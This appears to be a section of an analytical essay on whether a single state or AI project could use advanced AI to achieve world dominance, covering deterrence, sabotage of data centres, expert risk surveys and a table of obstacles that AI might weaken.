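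In a later version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving the other side alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving the other side alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if it thinks the chance of success is above 60 percent. If failure would bring nuclear retaliation, which it values at −200, the chance must be above about 87 percent. Even a leader that would probably win may therefore hold back if it is unsure of success and has a lot to lose.

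### A world government by default

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues more directly that a single actor could come to dominate. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and will probably choose its own governing board. If the AI then rapidly improves itself until it is superintelligent, the board will control something far more powerful than anything its rivals have. It might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise a robot army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Whether to share that power would be up to the board, which would have become a world government without anyone planning it.

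The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can go without outside help. Forethought, a research group, regards all three as unknown. It thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. Anthropic quickly obeyed the Commerce Department in June 2026, which supports this view.

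No one would have authority over a government project, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chips unless they got access to the AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan would therefore have some influence over a US project. This check would be weaker if the countries in the chip supply chain ran the project together. Forethought still favours a joint project by democratic countries, because no single government could turn it into a dictatorship. It also recommends promising outsiders large benefits and respect for their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the AI or bomb the data centres.

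### Sabotage

Outsiders might well attack if they expected to lose their independence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could keep any one state from dominating. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence could hack its training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres or power stations. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect to finish such a project undisturbed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers.

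Large data centres are easier to find and destroy than submarines, but it's much harder to know when to strike. Satellite photographs don't reveal what a data centre's chips are doing, and AI may improve gradually, without any step that obviously calls for an attack. A state might also discover better training methods that need no new buildings.

Sabotage may also only delay a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Bombing would do more damage, but a Chinese attack on data centres in Tennessee could start a nuclear war. China would attack only if it feared American domination more than that war, and the threat would deter American leaders only if they believed it did. So the threat of sabotage makes a fast, open attempt at dominance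 riskier, but gives little protection against a lead that grows slowly or in secret.

### Would a leader want to take over?

Some sceptics doubt that one actor will ever be strong enough to dominate. Wealth, company revenue and national power are all unequally divided, but it's rare for anyone to hold more than 80 percent of the total, and the sceptics expect power among AI systems to follow the same pattern. That expectation depends on the choice of comparison, since among animal species, humans hold nearly all the power.

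Sceptics also argue that war is wasteful and risky, so even an actor that could conquer everyone would usually do better by trading with them. The weaker its rivals are, the less they threaten it and the less it gains by defeating them. Grace argues similarly that taking over the universe would help her find romance but would take an absurd amount of effort.

This is a good reason to expect restraint from a secure leader. A leader that expects others to catch up has less reason to hold back, because it may have only a few months in which it could win. In 1949 the United States lost its nuclear monopoly without having used it to stop the Soviet bomb, so leaders don't always seize such chances. But a future government might see more at stake, especially if it thought the next country to catch up would not show the same restraint.

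### What experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered in three rounds and could change their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. On average they gave power centralisation more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it.

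This is not an estimate of the chance that one actor will dominate the world. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. A few companies could cause $100 billion in losses by abusing their market position while remaining fully subject to the law. The experts also put the chance of catastrophe above 5 percent for all 24 risks, which suggests that the threshold was low or that they overestimated small probabilities.

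They were about equally worried about competition. Saeri and colleagues report a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe from AI developers or states racing one another, if no one takes further precautions. Several strong rivals may prevent any one of them from taking over, but competition also gives each a reason to release its systems before they are safe.

### Which obstacles AI would weaken

AI would not affect all the old obstacles to world conquest equally.

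| Obstacle | How AI could weaken it | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable generals and governors | Copies of one AI system could replace them | The ruler would have to be able to trust the AI |
| Cost of holding territory | Robots and automated surveillance could replace occupying troops | Building enough robots would take years |
| Balancing | A leader might pull ahead before its rivals united | Rivals could attack early or withhold supplies |
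| Nuclear deterrence | Better sensors, hacking and missile defence might disarm an enemy | A few surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's cities |
| Reliance on foreign suppliers | AI could help to design substitutes | Factories and machines take years to build |

AI would ease the problem of delegation most, because a government could run as many copies of a loyal AI system as its chips could support.

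Balancing by other states may or may not stop one actor from becoming dominant. Qin's rivals had more than a century to unite against it and failed, so modern states might well fail if they had only a year. But modern states can destroy a data centre from thousands of kilometres away, whereas Qin's rivals had to march an army to its capital.

Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle to judge. Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI to produce swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for each missile. This is all conceivable, but an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same moment, and could not rehearse the attack on the real targets. Its rivals could respond to better sensors by building more launchers or hiding them better,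 and they could use AI to do it.

Most of these changes require hardware as well as software. A superintelligent system might design a better submarine detector in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build thousands of them and place them in the oceans, where other navies could see them and object. Until robots can do that work very quickly, a country that is months ahead in AI probably won't be able to disarm its rivals within months.
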